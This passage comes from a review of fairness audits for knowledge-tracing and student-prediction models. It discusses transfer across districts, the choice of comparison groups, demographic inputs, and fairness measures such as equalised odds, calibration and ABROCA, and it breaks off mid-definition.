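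The data covered 831 Grade 7 students in a mid-western district and 4,349 in a south-eastern one in 2021–22. About 60% of students were white in both districts, but 78% passed the English test in the mid-west and 49% in the south-east. The two states also set different tests. The researchers used a random half of each district's students for training and the other half for testing.

| Trained on | AUC in the mid-western district | AUC in the south-eastern district |
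|---|---|---|
| Mid-western district | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| South-eastern district | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The losses of 0.02 and 0.04 are small for a change of state, test and pass rate. In its home district, the south-eastern model was about equally accurate for white and non-white students and for girls and boys, but in the mid-western district it was clearly less accurate for non-white students and for boys. The mid-western model, trained on a fifth as many students, was about equally accurate for all of these groups in both districts. The model trained on both districts had the same weakness as the south-eastern one, probably because most of its data came from the south-eastern district.

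Almoubayyed and colleagues therefore suggest that the mid-western model might be the better choice, despite its slightly lower overall AUC. Their comparison is weak evidence for this, because it consists of plotted curves without gap figures or statistical tests. About 90 of the roughly 415 students in the mid-western test set failed the English test, so each of the two groups contains only a few dozen students who failed. Still, the mid-western model had no visible gap on the same students, so the sample alone is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the models.

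The result fits the community college finding. The two districts had similar shares of white students, and the transferred model lost little accuracy, but a school could not have predicted the disparities between groups from either fact.

The overall loss may be small largely because every student did the same 36 steps in the same order before anything else, so the inputs had the same meaning in both districts. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modelability as a Strategy for Improving the Generalizability and Scalability*, argue that developers should design for this consistency. Their example is the number of posts a student makes on a discussion board, which may predict grades in a course that requires discussion but can't mean the same where posting is optional. Their models predict final grades from students' behaviour in CourseKata, an online textbook that many institutions use, and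 they report that the models generalised well across institutions.

This suggests a tutoring model may transfer more easily when it relies on the parts of the system that every school uses the same way. It may be less reliable where teachers choose the assignments, limit the hints or set the pace. If one district uses the tutor for homework and another in supervised lessons, identical logs can reflect quite different behaviour.

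### Duolingo across languages, countries and devices

*Fair Knowledge Tracing in Second Language Acquisition* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared groups of learners on Duolingo, a language-learning app. It used a public dataset that Duolingo released in 2018 to predict learners' mistakes in three tracks: English for Spanish speakers, Spanish for English speakers and French for English speakers.

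The table gives the AUC for each group for two models, gradient boosting and a neural network from *Multi-task Learning for Low-resource Second Language Acquisition Modeling* (2019). The network is trained on several languages together so that what it learns from languages with more data can help those with little, such as Czech.

| Track and model | All learners | Developed countries | Developing countries | iOS | Android | Web |
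|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, boosting | 0.856 | 0.865 | 0.853 | 0.860 | 0.858 | 0.842 |
| English, neural network | 0.858 | 0.863 | 0.856 | 0.860 | 0.859 | 0.849 |
| Spanish, boosting | 0.833 | 0.835 | 0.820 | 0.833 | 0.841 | 0.811 |
| Spanish, neural network | 0.830 | 0.832 | 0.818 | 0.831 | 0.840 | 0.800 |
| French, boosting | 0.851 | 0.851 | 0.854 | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.824 |
| French, neural network | 0.855 | 0.726 | 0.729 | 0.727 | 0.719 | 0.713 |

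The last row looks wrong. The network scores 0.855 for all French learners but no more than 0.73 in any group. An overall AUC can exceed the AUC in every group if the groups make mistakes at very different rates, but boosting shows no such pattern for the same learners. An error in calculating the group results is more likely. Tang and colleagues recommend boosting for French because it is more accurate and fairer, and the accuracy claim depends on these figures.

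In the other rows, the differences between developed and developing countries are small, at 0.015 or less. Tang and colleagues conclude that boosting is more biased against developing countries than the neural network, but the two models' results are too close to support that ranking without uncertainty intervals. In English, the difference between country groups is 0.012 for boosting and 0.007 for the neural network. In Spanish, it is 0.015 for boosting and 0.014 for the neural network.

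The device made more difference. Both models predicted less accurately for people who used the website than for those on phones or tablets, by up to 0.04 in Spanish. The study doesn't establish why, but web users may have received different exercises, such as more typing and less tapping, and the type of question strongly affected AUC on ASSISTments. Comparing devices on the same type of exercise would help testers tell whether a gap like this comes from the model or from the exercises.

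These results don't test transfer, because the training data included learners from every group and nobody trained a model on one track and tested it on another. The network's joint training doesn't test transfer either, since it includes the test language. Joint training also didn't help French much, although French was the smallest track. It raised the overall AUC by 0.004 and took 11 days, compared with an hour for boosting.

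Small gaps between countries on Duolingo are also little evidence that a maths model trained on US pupils will work in Brazil. Duolingo teaches languages, so its model should predict language mistakes. In a maths tutor, a student who can add fractions may still get a word problem wrong because it is in their second language, and a KT model will treat that mistake as evidence against mastery. Duolingo's learners also mostly choose to use it, while pupils usually use a maths tutor because a teacher assigned it.

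### A test plan for a new region or language

The tester should hold out whole institutions. With data from ten districts, they can train on nine, test on the tenth and repeat until each has been left out once. They should report all ten results, because an average loss of 0.02 could mean nine districts at 0.01 and one at 0.11. The number of institutions matters more than the number of students, because a million students in four districts still provide only four examples of how a district can differ. If the model will be used in another state or country, the tester should hold out all the districts in one state or country together.

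In each place, evaluators should compare the transferred model with a model trained on local data and with a simple baseline, using the same students. Comparison with the local model helps show whether poor predictions come from a failure to transfer or from answers that are hard to predict in that place, as it did in the PISA study. If there are no local data yet, a pilot in a few schools can supply them, and similarity scores can help choose the schools. A company will tend to run its pilot in schools that resemble its existing customers, where the test is easiest, so the pilot should include some of the least similar schools.

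A test for a new language should separate the effect of language from that of other changes. Moving a maths tutoring system from Texas to Mexico changes the language, curriculum, teachers and students at once, so a drop in AUC won't show which change caused it. A district that teaches the same maths course in English and Spanish offers a cleaner comparison. Testers can apply a model trained on the English version to students using the Spanish one, then compare its results for the two groups on the same questions.

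Testing word problems and purely numerical questions separately can also help explain why the model predicts less well. If the AUC falls from 0.75 to 0.66 on word problems but only from 0.76 to 0.75 on numerical ones, the translation or the students' reading is a more likely cause than their maths. Students who work in a second language need a separate comparison, since they may be a minority in both versions.

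The tester should also read a sample of the answers marked wrong. In many countries, students write 3.5 as "3,5", and a grader that accepts only a decimal point will reject it. The tester can't detect this from the AUC if the test data contain the same grading mistakes.

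## Choosing which students to compare, by ability and by background

An audit is a planned comparison of a model's performance across groups of learners, and its result depends on how the tester forms the groups. Ability groups should come first, because a tutoring system has the data to form them even where schools record nothing about students' backgrounds. They also help to explain gaps between other groups since, for example, students from poorer families often have lower attainment.

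### Three definitions of ability

Testers can group students by earlier attainment, by their scores on a separate test or by the outcome the model predicts, but grouping by that outcome gives misleading results.

A student's earlier attainment might be last year's grade or, if the model is tested only on later answers, the share of questions answered correctly in the first month. Meng, Zhang and Lin (2026), in *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models*, divided students into four groups by earlier accuracy. In the most unequal case, the strongest quarter reached the mastery threshold 3.26 times as often as the weakest. Teachers know students' earlier attainment when they make decisions, so they can identify which students a result applies to. But an adaptive tutor gives stronger students harder questions, so two students who both answered 70% correctly may differ widely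 in ability.

A separate test, such as a state exam, avoids this problem because everyone answers the same questions. It also keeps the tutor's grading mistakes from affecting how students are grouped. But the results may be months old, and a school may have them for only some students.

Grouping students by outcome makes even a good model look inaccurate for the lowest scorers, as with the StudyChat quartiles, and also for the highest scorers. Suppose 1,000 students each have a 70% chance of answering any question correctly, and a model predicts 0.7 for all of them. On a ten-question test, about 150 students will get five or fewer right by chance, and about 150 will get nine or ten right. If the tester groups students by those results, the model seems to overestimate the low scorers and underestimate the high scorers, each by at least 20 percentage points. If the tester groups them by an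 earlier ten-question test instead, both groups average 70% on the new one and the apparent errors disappear.

The tester also has to decide whether to set cut-offs within each school or across all of them. The lowest quarter of a selective school may outperform the average student elsewhere, so comparing "weaker students" between schools requires the same cut-off in each.

### Why AUC falls within an ability group

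AUC is usually lower within an ability group than over all students, even if the model is equally good for everyone. Statisticians call this range restriction. In the made-up example below, the model makes 100 predictions at each of four levels, and the prediction at each level matches the actual rate of correct answers.

| Ability group | Predicted chance of a correct answer | Right answers | Wrong answers |
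|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 0.3 | 30 | 70 |
| Weaker | 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| Stronger | 0.7 | 70 | 30 |
| Stronger | 0.9 | 90 | 10 |

Over all 400 answers, the AUC is 0.76. The weaker students gave 80 right and 120 wrong answers, which make 9,600 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The model ranks 3,500 of these pairs correctly and gives equal predictions in 4,600, which count as half, so the AUC for weaker students is 0.60. For the stronger students it is 0.66. The overall AUC is higher because it includes many easy pairs, in which a stronger student was right and a weaker one was wrong.

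The two groups' AUCs also differ from each other by 0.05, although the model made no systematic error for either. Among stronger students, wrong answers fall from 30 at the lower prediction to 10 at the higher one. Among weaker students, they fall from 70 to 50, a smaller proportional drop, so the predictions separate right answers from wrong ones less well.

A low AUC within a group is therefore not enough to show unfair treatment. The tester can estimate the AUC that the predictions imply by simulating right and wrong answers from the predicted probabilities and calculating the AUC on those answers. For the weaker students in the table, this would average about 0.60. If the real answers gave 0.53, the model would be ranking these students worse than its own predictions imply. But the check would miss a model that predicts 0.4 for every weaker student, because both AUCs would then be 0.5.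 The tester should also run a baseline or another model on the same group to see whether better ranking is possible.

The narrowest group is one student. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports AUC for individual students and finds that it varies widely, especially on ASSISTments data from 2009. A per-student AUC leaves out all differences between students, so it isn't comparable with an ordinary AUC. It is also unreliable for a student who got only one or two questions wrong.

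### Reading ability in MATHia

Comparing only the size of errors can miss a difference in their direction. Stinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) found an example in MATHia, which uses BKT to determine when students have mastered a skill. *Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability* covers 8,549 students from one school district over two years and the 50 skills that the most students had completed. An answer counted as correct only if the student got it right on the first attempt without a hint. About 24% of the students each year were weaker readers, whom the paper calls emerging readers.

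The researchers compared the groups' root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared prediction error. It differed by only 0.003 in 2021–22 and 0.001 in 2022–23, and the intervals for both differences included zero. But on average, the predictions were too high for one group and too low for the other.

| Year | Readers | Actual rate | Average prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
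| 2021–22 | Weaker | 0.687 | 0.708 | +0.021 |
| 2021–22 | Stronger | 0.776 | 0.752 | −0.024 |
| 2022–23 | Weaker | 0.673 | 0.679 | +0.006 |
| 2022–23 | Stronger | 0.748 | 0.733 | −0.015 |

The paper calls the actual rate "mastery", but it appears to be the share of correct first attempts.

In 2021–22, the model overestimated weaker readers by 2.1 percentage points and underestimated stronger readers by 2.4. Squaring removed the difference in direction, leaving two positive numbers of similar size. The errors also had little effect on the total squared error, most of which comes from the difficulty of predicting single answers. Removing an average error of 2.1 points would lower a root mean squared error of 0.386 only to about 0.385. To find such errors, the tester has to subtract the actual rate from the average prediction in each group and keep the sign.

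The real gap between the groups was 8.9 points, but the model predicted only 4.4, probably because standard BKT uses the same starting probability and learning rate for every student. If the mastery estimates are off in the same way, the tutor ends practice slightly too early for weaker readers and slightly too late for stronger ones. The evidence from the second year, 2022–23, is less certain. The average predictions differ by 5.4 points, which is outside the reported interval for that difference (3.2 to 4.5), so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

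Gaps in predictions were much larger for some skills. The worst example was "apply exponent", where the model predicted mastery 26 percentage points less often for weaker readers than for stronger ones. The reported ratio of 0.61 between the two rates implies rates of about 41% and 67%. Stinar and colleagues count 36 of the 50 skills as biased against weaker readers because the model predicted mastery for them less often.

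These gaps may reflect real differences in performance. If 41% of weaker readers and 67% of stronger readers answered the exponent questions correctly, the predictions were accurate, but the paper doesn't give the actual rates for each skill. Lower predictions on most skills are to be expected when weaker readers answer fewer questions correctly overall. In 2021–22, the average prediction for weaker readers was too high, so raising it to close the gap would have made it less accurate.

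A poor model can also have a small gap. The skill that looked fairest, "geometric transform", had a gap of 0.9 points because the model predicted mastery for almost everyone. The model's AUC on that skill was 0.51, barely better than chance.

BKT can predict answers accurately and still estimate mastery unfairly, because it counts a mistake caused by misreading the question as evidence against the student's maths skill. Stinar and colleagues suggest adding reading as a separate skill on steps that require a lot of it, so that the model can attribute some mistakes to reading.

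### Groups inferred by another model

The reading groups in the MATHia study came from another model that predicts state English test results, much as the one Almoubayyed and colleagues transferred between districts does. Stinar and colleagues labelled students with the lowest 25% of predictions in each grade as weaker readers. This gave every student a label, even though developers of widely used software rarely have test scores or demographic data for all their users.

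A fixed 25% cut-off may not match the share of students who struggle. In the south-eastern district that Almoubayyed and colleagues studied, 51% of students failed the English test, so a 25% cut-off would class at least half of those who failed as stronger readers.

Wrong labels can also make a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose 25 of 100 students are weak readers, who answer 60% of questions correctly, while the others answer 80%. A model labels 25 students as weak readers, but only 15 of them are. The labelled group then averages 68% and everyone else about 77%, so the measured gap is about 9 points instead of 20.

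Inferred groups can also make reading seem more important than it is. The reading model's inputs come from MATHia itself, so its "weaker readers" probably include some students who read well but struggle with the software. These students may do worse in MATHia for reasons unrelated to reading. Before relying on inferred groups, the tester should obtain real reading scores for a sample of students and check how often the labels are right, separately for boys and girls and for students with different home languages.

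### Learners with short histories

New learners are another group to compare, because a KT model has few answers to estimate their knowledge from. In *Fair When Sparse, Accurate When Rich* (2026), Zhang, Guo and Li tried to improve predictions for these learners by adding chat data. Their 2,678 students used a middle-school maths platform with a chatbot. A language model turned each conversation into features, such as signs of confusion and apparent mastery of the unit. In one version, a small added network called a gate set the relative weight of the chats and the answers at each step. Its training penalised large differences in performance between ten groups of students, grouped by the number of problems they had attempted.

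| Model | Mean AUC of the ten groups | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| DKT, answers only | 0.599 | 0.540 | 0.645 |
| DKT with chat features | 0.592 | 0.544 | 0.631 |
| DKT with chat features and gate | 0.609 | 0.566 | 0.651 |
| SAKT, answers only | 0.579 | 0.483 | 0.616 |
| SAKT with chat features | 0.575 | 0.516 | 0.611 |
| SAKT with chat features and gate | 0.603 | 0.567 | 0.635 |

Chat features alone slightly lowered the mean AUC, while adding the gate raised both the mean and the lowest AUC. The result is encouraging but weak. The logs contain 10,877 attempts, about four per student, so even most of the "rich" histories were probably short. The paper gives no uncertainty intervals, and the lowest of ten noisy figures will be low partly by chance.

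The paper also describes its groups in two incompatible ways. In the methods section, it groups students by their total number of attempts, but in the results section, it groups predictions by how far each student had progressed through their own history. Suppose one student answers four questions in total and another answers 200. The first student's second answer comes at 50% progress, and the second student's twentieth at 10%. Grouping by progress would treat the twentieth answer as the earlier one, though the model has far more information about that student by then.

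Neither measure is available when the tutor makes a prediction, because nobody knows yet when the student will stop. Total practice also mixes students who gave up with students who finished quickly because they had mastered the skill. It is better to group predictions by the number of answers the student has given so far, both on the skill and in the whole system.

Students who leave a skill partway through complicate this method. In some earlier datasets, only a half or a third of the students who began a skill reached an eighth question, so the AUC for eighth answers covers a different group of students from the AUC for first answers. On ASSISTments, Zhang and colleagues avoided this by leaving out students with fewer than eight answers on a skill. A tester can do the same, but should report those students as a separate group.

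### Demographic groups, intersections and self-described identities

The tester should compare demographic groups first over all students and then within ability groups. Suppose a model is less accurate for students from poorer families overall, but equally accurate for poorer and richer students with similar earlier attainment. The likely cause is that the model predicts less well for low attainers, and a larger share of poorer students are low attainers. Poorer students still receive worse predictions overall, but the developer now knows to look for a problem in how the model predicts for low attainers.

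The difficulty of the questions can also differ between groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) used Eedi data to test models that decline to make a prediction when they are uncertain. With the overall rate set at 20%, the models declined to make about 20% of predictions in every ability quartile and 19–22% in each gender group. But the rate rose from 15–18% in Years 5–8 to 22–29% in Years 9–11. The paper attributes this rise to older students getting harder questions, which is plausible and could be tested by comparing year groups on questions of similar difficulty.

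The groups worth comparing also depend on the place. Yanagiura, Yano and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Algorithmic Fairness for First-Term College Grade Prediction Models*, studied 2,457 students at a private Japanese university. Japanese universities rarely record race, family income or whether a student's parents went to college, so the researchers formed an at-risk group of students who belonged to at least two demographic or academic categories associated with low grades. Their model had a lower AUC for this group. It also underestimated the risk of low grades for at-risk students with low risk scores, which could lead the university to overlook students who need help. Range restriction might explain some of the AUC gap but not the underestimated risk.

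Comparing students by one attribute at a time can hide errors that affect combinations of attributes. Suppose a model overestimates the scores of weaker-reading girls and stronger-reading boys by five points, and underestimates those of stronger-reading girls and weaker-reading boys by five. If the four groups are the same size, the average error is zero for girls, boys, weaker readers and stronger readers. The tester would find the problem only by comparing groups defined by both gender and reading ability.

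However, the number of groups grows quickly. Two genders, two income levels, two home languages and three ability levels make 24 groups, so a sample of 600 students averages only 25 per group. Testers should choose a few combinations in advance, based on how the tutor might go wrong. For a maths tutor with many word problems, home language combined with maths attainment is a sensible choice.

Standard categories may also miss differences that matter to students. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in Affect Detectors with Constructed Categories of Student Identity* (Nasiar, Belitz and colleagues, 2025) used the Twenty Statements Test, in which people describe who they are in their own words. The researchers sorted the answers into categories and tested four detectors of students' emotions in a maths system. The confusion detector did better for boys than for girls and worse for West African students,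 whom a broad racial category would have combined with others. The performance of three of the four detectors also varied with how students described themselves as learners.

This evidence is about emotion detectors, so it doesn't show that KT models have the same gaps. Self-descriptions are also an unreliable way to form comparison groups, because some West African students may not mention that they are West African. Self-descriptions are most useful for finding groups the tester hadn't considered. Auditors can later ask students directly whether they belong to those groups.

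### Missing labels

An audit can cover only the students whose group the tester knows. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 71% of students in the Eedi data have no record of whether they qualify for free school meals or similar support. Its test data suggest that the students with this record aren't typical, since they answered about 58% of questions correctly, compared with about 64% for students with a recorded gender.

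The tester should treat students with no background label as a separate group and report its size, earlier attainment and prediction errors. If students with and without labels differ, the gap between labelled groups may not apply to everyone. Filling in the missing labels with the most common value would make the comparison less accurate, because it would put many poorer students in the richer group. It is better to collect labels for a random sample of the unlabelled students and check whether the gap among them is similar.

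### Demographic features as model inputs

Researchers disagree about whether models should use demographic data to make predictions as well as to check them. Supporters argue that two students with the same grades may face different obstacles, and that a model without background data does not account for this. Opponents argue that a model with this data would treat otherwise identical students differently because of their background.

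In *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021) compared models trained to predict dropout at a large US university with and without four features: gender, minority status, financial need and being the first in the family to attend college. Their data covered 93,457 residential students and 24,198 online students, and they tested the models on the 2018 entrants.

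The features made almost no difference to accuracy. For residential students, accuracy was 83.9% with or without them, only 0.8 percentage points better than predicting that everyone would stay. For online students, it was 75.8% with them and 75.6% without. Differences in accuracy between groups didn't change significantly either.

The features did slightly change how the model ranked students by risk. Among the 14,275 residential test students, first-generation students moved down the risk list by an average of 62 places, less than half a percent of its length, and the others moved up by 27. Yu and colleagues regard this as a small gain in fairness, because first-generation students drop out more often and the change works against that inequality. But if a college offers help to the students at the top of the list, the change makes first-generation students slightly less likely to get it.

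Yu and colleagues still prefer to include the features, partly because leaving them out could be a "colorblind" approach that ignores racism. Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues (2023), in *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables*, reply that including race can also lead to racist decisions. An adviser who learns that race raised a student's predicted risk may conclude that the school can't reduce that risk.

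The wider evidence on whether demographic features improve accuracy is mixed. According to Baker and colleagues, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) predicted college grades substantially better with race as an input, while other studies found no benefit or worse predictions. Baker and colleagues suggest that demographic features may help less when a model has plenty of other information. A tutoring system with hundreds of a student's answers is one example of such a model.

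A model can also become more accurate by copying unfair decisions. Baker and colleagues describe a model by Wolff and colleagues (2013) that predicted course grades better when it included race. Among students with identical assignment grades and participation, those from a disadvantaged group received lower course grades. The model may have predicted grades better because it had learned the instructors' bias.

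Another objection is that demographic inputs can obscure causes a school could address. If homeless students are often absent, a model with both features may attribute part of the effect of absence to homelessness. A counsellor reading the explanation of a prediction might then overlook attendance, which the school can influence. The homelessness feature also stays the same after help has worked, so it can keep a student's predicted risk too high.

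In knowledge tracing, a demographic input could give some students extra work because of their background. In the worked example for BKT, a student who starts with a 0.3 probability of mastery passes the 0.95 threshold after three correct answers. If the model starts students from poorer families at 0.1, three correct answers bring the estimate only to 0.945, so those students need a fourth. The lower starting value might be accurate on average, but it would hold back a student from a poorer family who had already mastered the skill.

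The case for leaving demographic features out of the inputs is therefore stronger for tutoring systems, because these features offer little benefit when past answers are available and they visibly disadvantage individual students. A college that wants to use demographic features to predict dropout should train the model with and without them on its own data, then check which students gain or lose a place on the list for support.

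Leaving demographic features out of a model doesn't remove all the information they contain. Yu and colleagues could partly predict gender from the remaining inputs, though not the other three attributes. A school that excludes demographic data from the model therefore still needs it for the audit.

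## Choosing a fairness measure from the decision the tutor makes

After choosing which groups to compare, a tester needs to decide what should be equal across them. Computer scientists have proposed more than 20 fairness measures, and the same model can look fair by one and unfair by another. Choosing a measure is easier if the tester first identifies what decision the tutor makes with the prediction and how a wrong decision would harm a student.

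### Ending practice too early or too late

A tutor that uses a mastery threshold can end practice before the student has mastered the skill, which leaves a gap in what later topics build on. It can also cause overpractice, which is practice that continues after mastery and wastes the student's time. According to *Simulating Learners' Task-Selection Strategies and System Constraints in Mastery Learning* (2026), overpractice is particularly common when problems involve several skills, because a student who still needs one of them has to repeat the others.

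*Optimizing Mastery Learning by Fast-Forwarding Over-Practice Steps* (2025) counted the steps that real students completed on a skill after their predicted error rate had fallen below 5%. For each skill, a considerable number of students overpractised. This count relies on the model's predictions, so it leaves out students who have mastered a skill but whom the model still underestimates.

Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) makes both mistakes when its parameters don't fit a student. In the earlier worked example, three correct answers raised the mastery estimate to 0.98, with an assumed guess rate of 0.2. For students whose true guess rate is 0.4, perhaps because they copy some answers, the right figure is 0.89. The tutor ends practice once its estimate reaches 0.95, so about 11 in 100 of these students move on without mastery, although the tutor's estimate implies only 2.

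Students who slip more often than the model assumes, for example because they misread questions in a second language, get too much practice. After two correct answers and a wrong one, a tutor set to a slip rate of 0.1 estimates mastery at 0.63. If the true slip rate is 0.3, the estimate should be 0.75.

### Simulations of slow and fast learners

Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, simulated how using a wrong model of learning causes more of these mistakes for some students than for others. Slow learners had a 5% chance of mastering a skill at each question, and fast learners had a 30% chance. All students started without the skill and had guess and slip rates of 20%.

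The researchers fitted one BKT model to 200 simulated students, with each student equally likely to be slow or fast. Its learning rate of 0.096 was too high for slow learners and too low for fast ones. They then used the model to decide when to end practice for 5,000 learners of each type, and compared it with other stopping rules. The table shows the share of students who hadn't learned the skill when practice ended, and the average number of unneeded questions for those who had.

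| Stopping rule | Slow learners without the skill | Fast learners without the skill | Unneeded questions, slow | Unneeded questions, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One BKT model for everyone | 5.5% | 0.3% | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| BKT with each group's true parameters | 3.0% | 2.0% | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Three correct answers in a row | 10.3% | 0.9% | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Five correct answers in a row | 0.4% | 0.02% | 9.9 | 9.8 |
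| Additive factor model | 0.2% | 0.02% | 19.4 | 9.7 |

With one BKT model for everyone, 2.9% of all students moved on without the skill. A threshold of 0.95 allows 5%, so a tester who looked only at the average would see no problem. Giving every student the same number of questions was much worse, requiring about 46 unneeded questions per student to make the gap as small as BKT's.

Fitting separate parameters for each group helps only if students master a skill all at once, as BKT assumes. Another simulation used the additive factor model, in which a student's chance of answering correctly rises a little with each question. When the shared BKT model ended practice, slow learners had a 49% chance of answering the next question correctly and fast learners had a 60% chance. Separate BKT models left the gap at 11 points and lowered both figures, to 45% and 56%. The separate models had fitted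 slip rates of about 0.44, so they could count a student as having mastered the skill even if the student got almost half the questions wrong.

Doroudi and Brunskill also built a tutor that used the additive factor model and refitted it to each student's answers as they worked. This tutor brought both groups in this simulation to about 96%. When students learned all at once, almost all of them learned the material, but the tutor gave slow learners nearly three times the practice they needed. Doroudi and Brunskill treat this extra practice as a secondary concern because they define a fair outcome as both groups reaching the same level of knowledge, even if one takes longer.

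### Evidence from real learners

A sixfold difference in learning rates is large, so the gap in classrooms may differ in size from the simulated one. But there is evidence of the same kind of error with real students. Doroudi and Brunskill cite Corbett and Anderson's original study, in which below-average students got more practice than others but still less than they needed. These students did worse on the final test than the model predicted. Adjusting the parameters to each student improved the predictions. In later experiments, weaker students still tended to score lower, although the model estimated that nearly everyone had mastered the material.

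Khan Academy, an online learning platform, found a similar pattern with a rule of ten correct answers in a row. Students who needed more questions to get ten in a row were more likely to get the next question wrong.

*ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers and Baker, 2025) summarises a newer study by Zambrano and colleagues, which found that BKT performed almost equally well across race, gender, socio-economic status, special needs and English-learner status. This is compatible with the simulations, because every demographic group contains both slow and fast learners. If 60% of one group and 40% of another were slow learners, the shared BKT model in the simulation would leave 3.4% of the first group and 2.4% of the second without the skill. The gap between the two groups would be 1 percentage point, compared with 5.2 points between slow and fast learners.

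The threshold also doesn't always determine when practice ends. In a large trial of an algebra tutor, *Mastery Learning in Practice* (Israni, Pane and Sales, 2018) found that students frequently moved on from sections without demonstrating mastery. This happened more often in the second year, when the tutor had a larger effect on learning. Other things may have changed between the years, but the result is a reason not to assume every early exit does harm. A tester should record whether the model, the teacher or the student ended practice, to avoid attributing someone else's decision to the model.

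### Measures of the tutor's decisions

To compare the main fairness measures, suppose a tutor has 1,000 students in group A and 1,000 in group B. It predicts whether each student has mastered a skill and ends practice for those it predicts have mastered it. A separate test then shows that 60% of group A and 40% of group B had mastered the skill. In both groups, the model correctly predicted mastery for 80% of the students who had mastered it and wrongly predicted mastery for 20% of those who had not.

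| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Mastered, practice ends | 480 | 320 |
| Mastered, practice continues | 120 | 80 |
| Not mastered, practice ends | 80 | 120 |
| Not mastered, practice continues | 320 | 480 |

In the formulas below, Y = 1 means the student has mastered the skill, D = 1 means the tutor ends practice, and G is the student's group.

Statistical parity requires the tutor to end practice equally often in both groups:

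P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

Here the rates are 56% and 44%, so statistical parity fails by 12 points. This measure ignores who has mastered the skill, so a tutor could satisfy it by ending practice for students who have mastered the skill in group A and for random students in group B. The counts of "biased" skills in the MATHia reading study had the same weakness.

Equalised odds, which *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) introduced, compares students who have the same actual outcome:

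P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1

With y = 1, this is the true positive rate, which is 80% in both groups. With y = 0, it is the false positive rate, which is 20% in both. Equalised odds therefore holds, and a student without mastery has the same chance of moving on too early in either group. But equalised odds doesn't depend on how many such students each group has. The tutor moves 80 students on too early in group A and 120 in group B.

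Predictive parity compares students for whom the tutor made the same decision:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

Of the students whose practice the tutor ends, 86% in group A have mastered the skill (480 of 560), compared with 73% in group B (320 of 440). Predictive parity therefore fails, and a teacher who relies on the tutor's decision to end practice will be wrong nearly twice as often in group B.

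Predictive parity can also hold for a plainly unfair system. Kizilcec and Lee (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Education*, give the example of a course in which 25% of men and 50% of women drop out. A model could flag every man and only a few women, chosen so that 25% of the flagged women drop out. Predictive parity would hold, but nearly all the women who needed help would not be flagged.

### Measures of predicted probabilities

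Before the tutor makes a decision, a model usually produces a probability, p, that the student has mastered the skill. Suppose the model in the example gives 0.8 to every student whose practice ends and 0.2 to everyone else. These probabilities are exactly right for the two groups together, since 800 of the 1,000 students given 0.8 have mastered the skill, as have 200 of the 1,000 given 0.2.

Calibration by group requires the probabilities to be right in each group separately:

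P(Y = 1 | p = s, G = g) = s, for every probability s and group g

The example fails the calibration test, because a prediction of 0.8 corresponds to 86% in group A and 73% in group B. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) describes calibration as a widely accepted standard in educational testing, where a test that meets it is "free from predictive bias". The paper also notes that calibrated probabilities can fail predictive parity at a threshold, because one group may have most of its predictions just above the threshold while the other has most of them far above it.

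Calibration doesn't guarantee that predictions are useful. A model that predicts 0.6 for everyone in group A and 0.4 for everyone in group B can be perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish between students within a group.

Signed error summarises calibration in one number per group:

signed error = average of p − average of Y

The average prediction is 0.536 in group A, where 60% have mastered the skill, and 0.464 in group B, where 40% have. The model underestimates group A by 6.4 percentage points and overestimates group B by the same amount. Measuring this signed error takes fewer students than a full calibration check, but opposite errors within a group cancel out.

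### Measures of ranking

The formula for the AUC gap is:

AUC gap = maximum over groups g and h of |AUC(g) − AUC(h)|

In the example, both groups have an AUC of 0.80, so the AUC gap is zero even though the model overestimates group B. The gap also tends to grow with the number of groups, because adding a group cannot reduce the largest difference. In a study of four universities, Gardner and colleagues defined groups by combinations of attributes and found gaps that were hidden when they compared groups on one attribute.

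Two groups can have the same AUC even if the model serves them differently at particular thresholds. An ROC curve shows this by plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. AUC is the area under the curve. Gardner, Brooks and Baker (2019), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis*, proposed ABROCA, the area between two groups' curves:

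ABROCA = ∫ |ROC_A(t) − ROC_B(t)| dt, for t from 0 to 1

Suppose one group's ROC curve runs in straight lines from the bottom-left corner to a true positive rate of 70% at a false positive rate of 20%, and then to the top-right corner. The other group's curve does the same through 80% and 30%. Both have an AUC of 0.75, but the curves cross, and ABROCA is about 0.045. The model finds a larger share of the first group's positives at low false positive rates and a larger share of the second group's at higher rates.

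ABROCA includes thresholds that the tutor never uses, although a tester can limit it to a relevant range. It also doesn't show which group is worse off, and chance inflates it in small samples. Gardner, Brooks and Baker give its practical range as 0.5 to 1, but this is the range of AUC, and their own average ABROCA values are all below 0.04.

Those averages come from five dropout models on 44 large online courses. Naive Bayes, a simple probability model, had the lowest average ABROCA (0.018) but also the lowest AUC (0.56), close to chance. A decision tree had the highest AUC (0.72) and an ABROCA of 0.028. The tester should therefore report ABROCA alongside each group's AUC.

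### MADD and other distances between predictions

Verger, Lallé and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Model “MADD”?*, argue that equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because similar error rates can hide errors that harm one group more. Their measure, MADD, compares the predictions themselves. The tester rounds each predicted probability, for example to the nearest 0.01, and finds the share of each group at every value k:

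MADD = Σ |share of A at k − share of B at k|, summed over k

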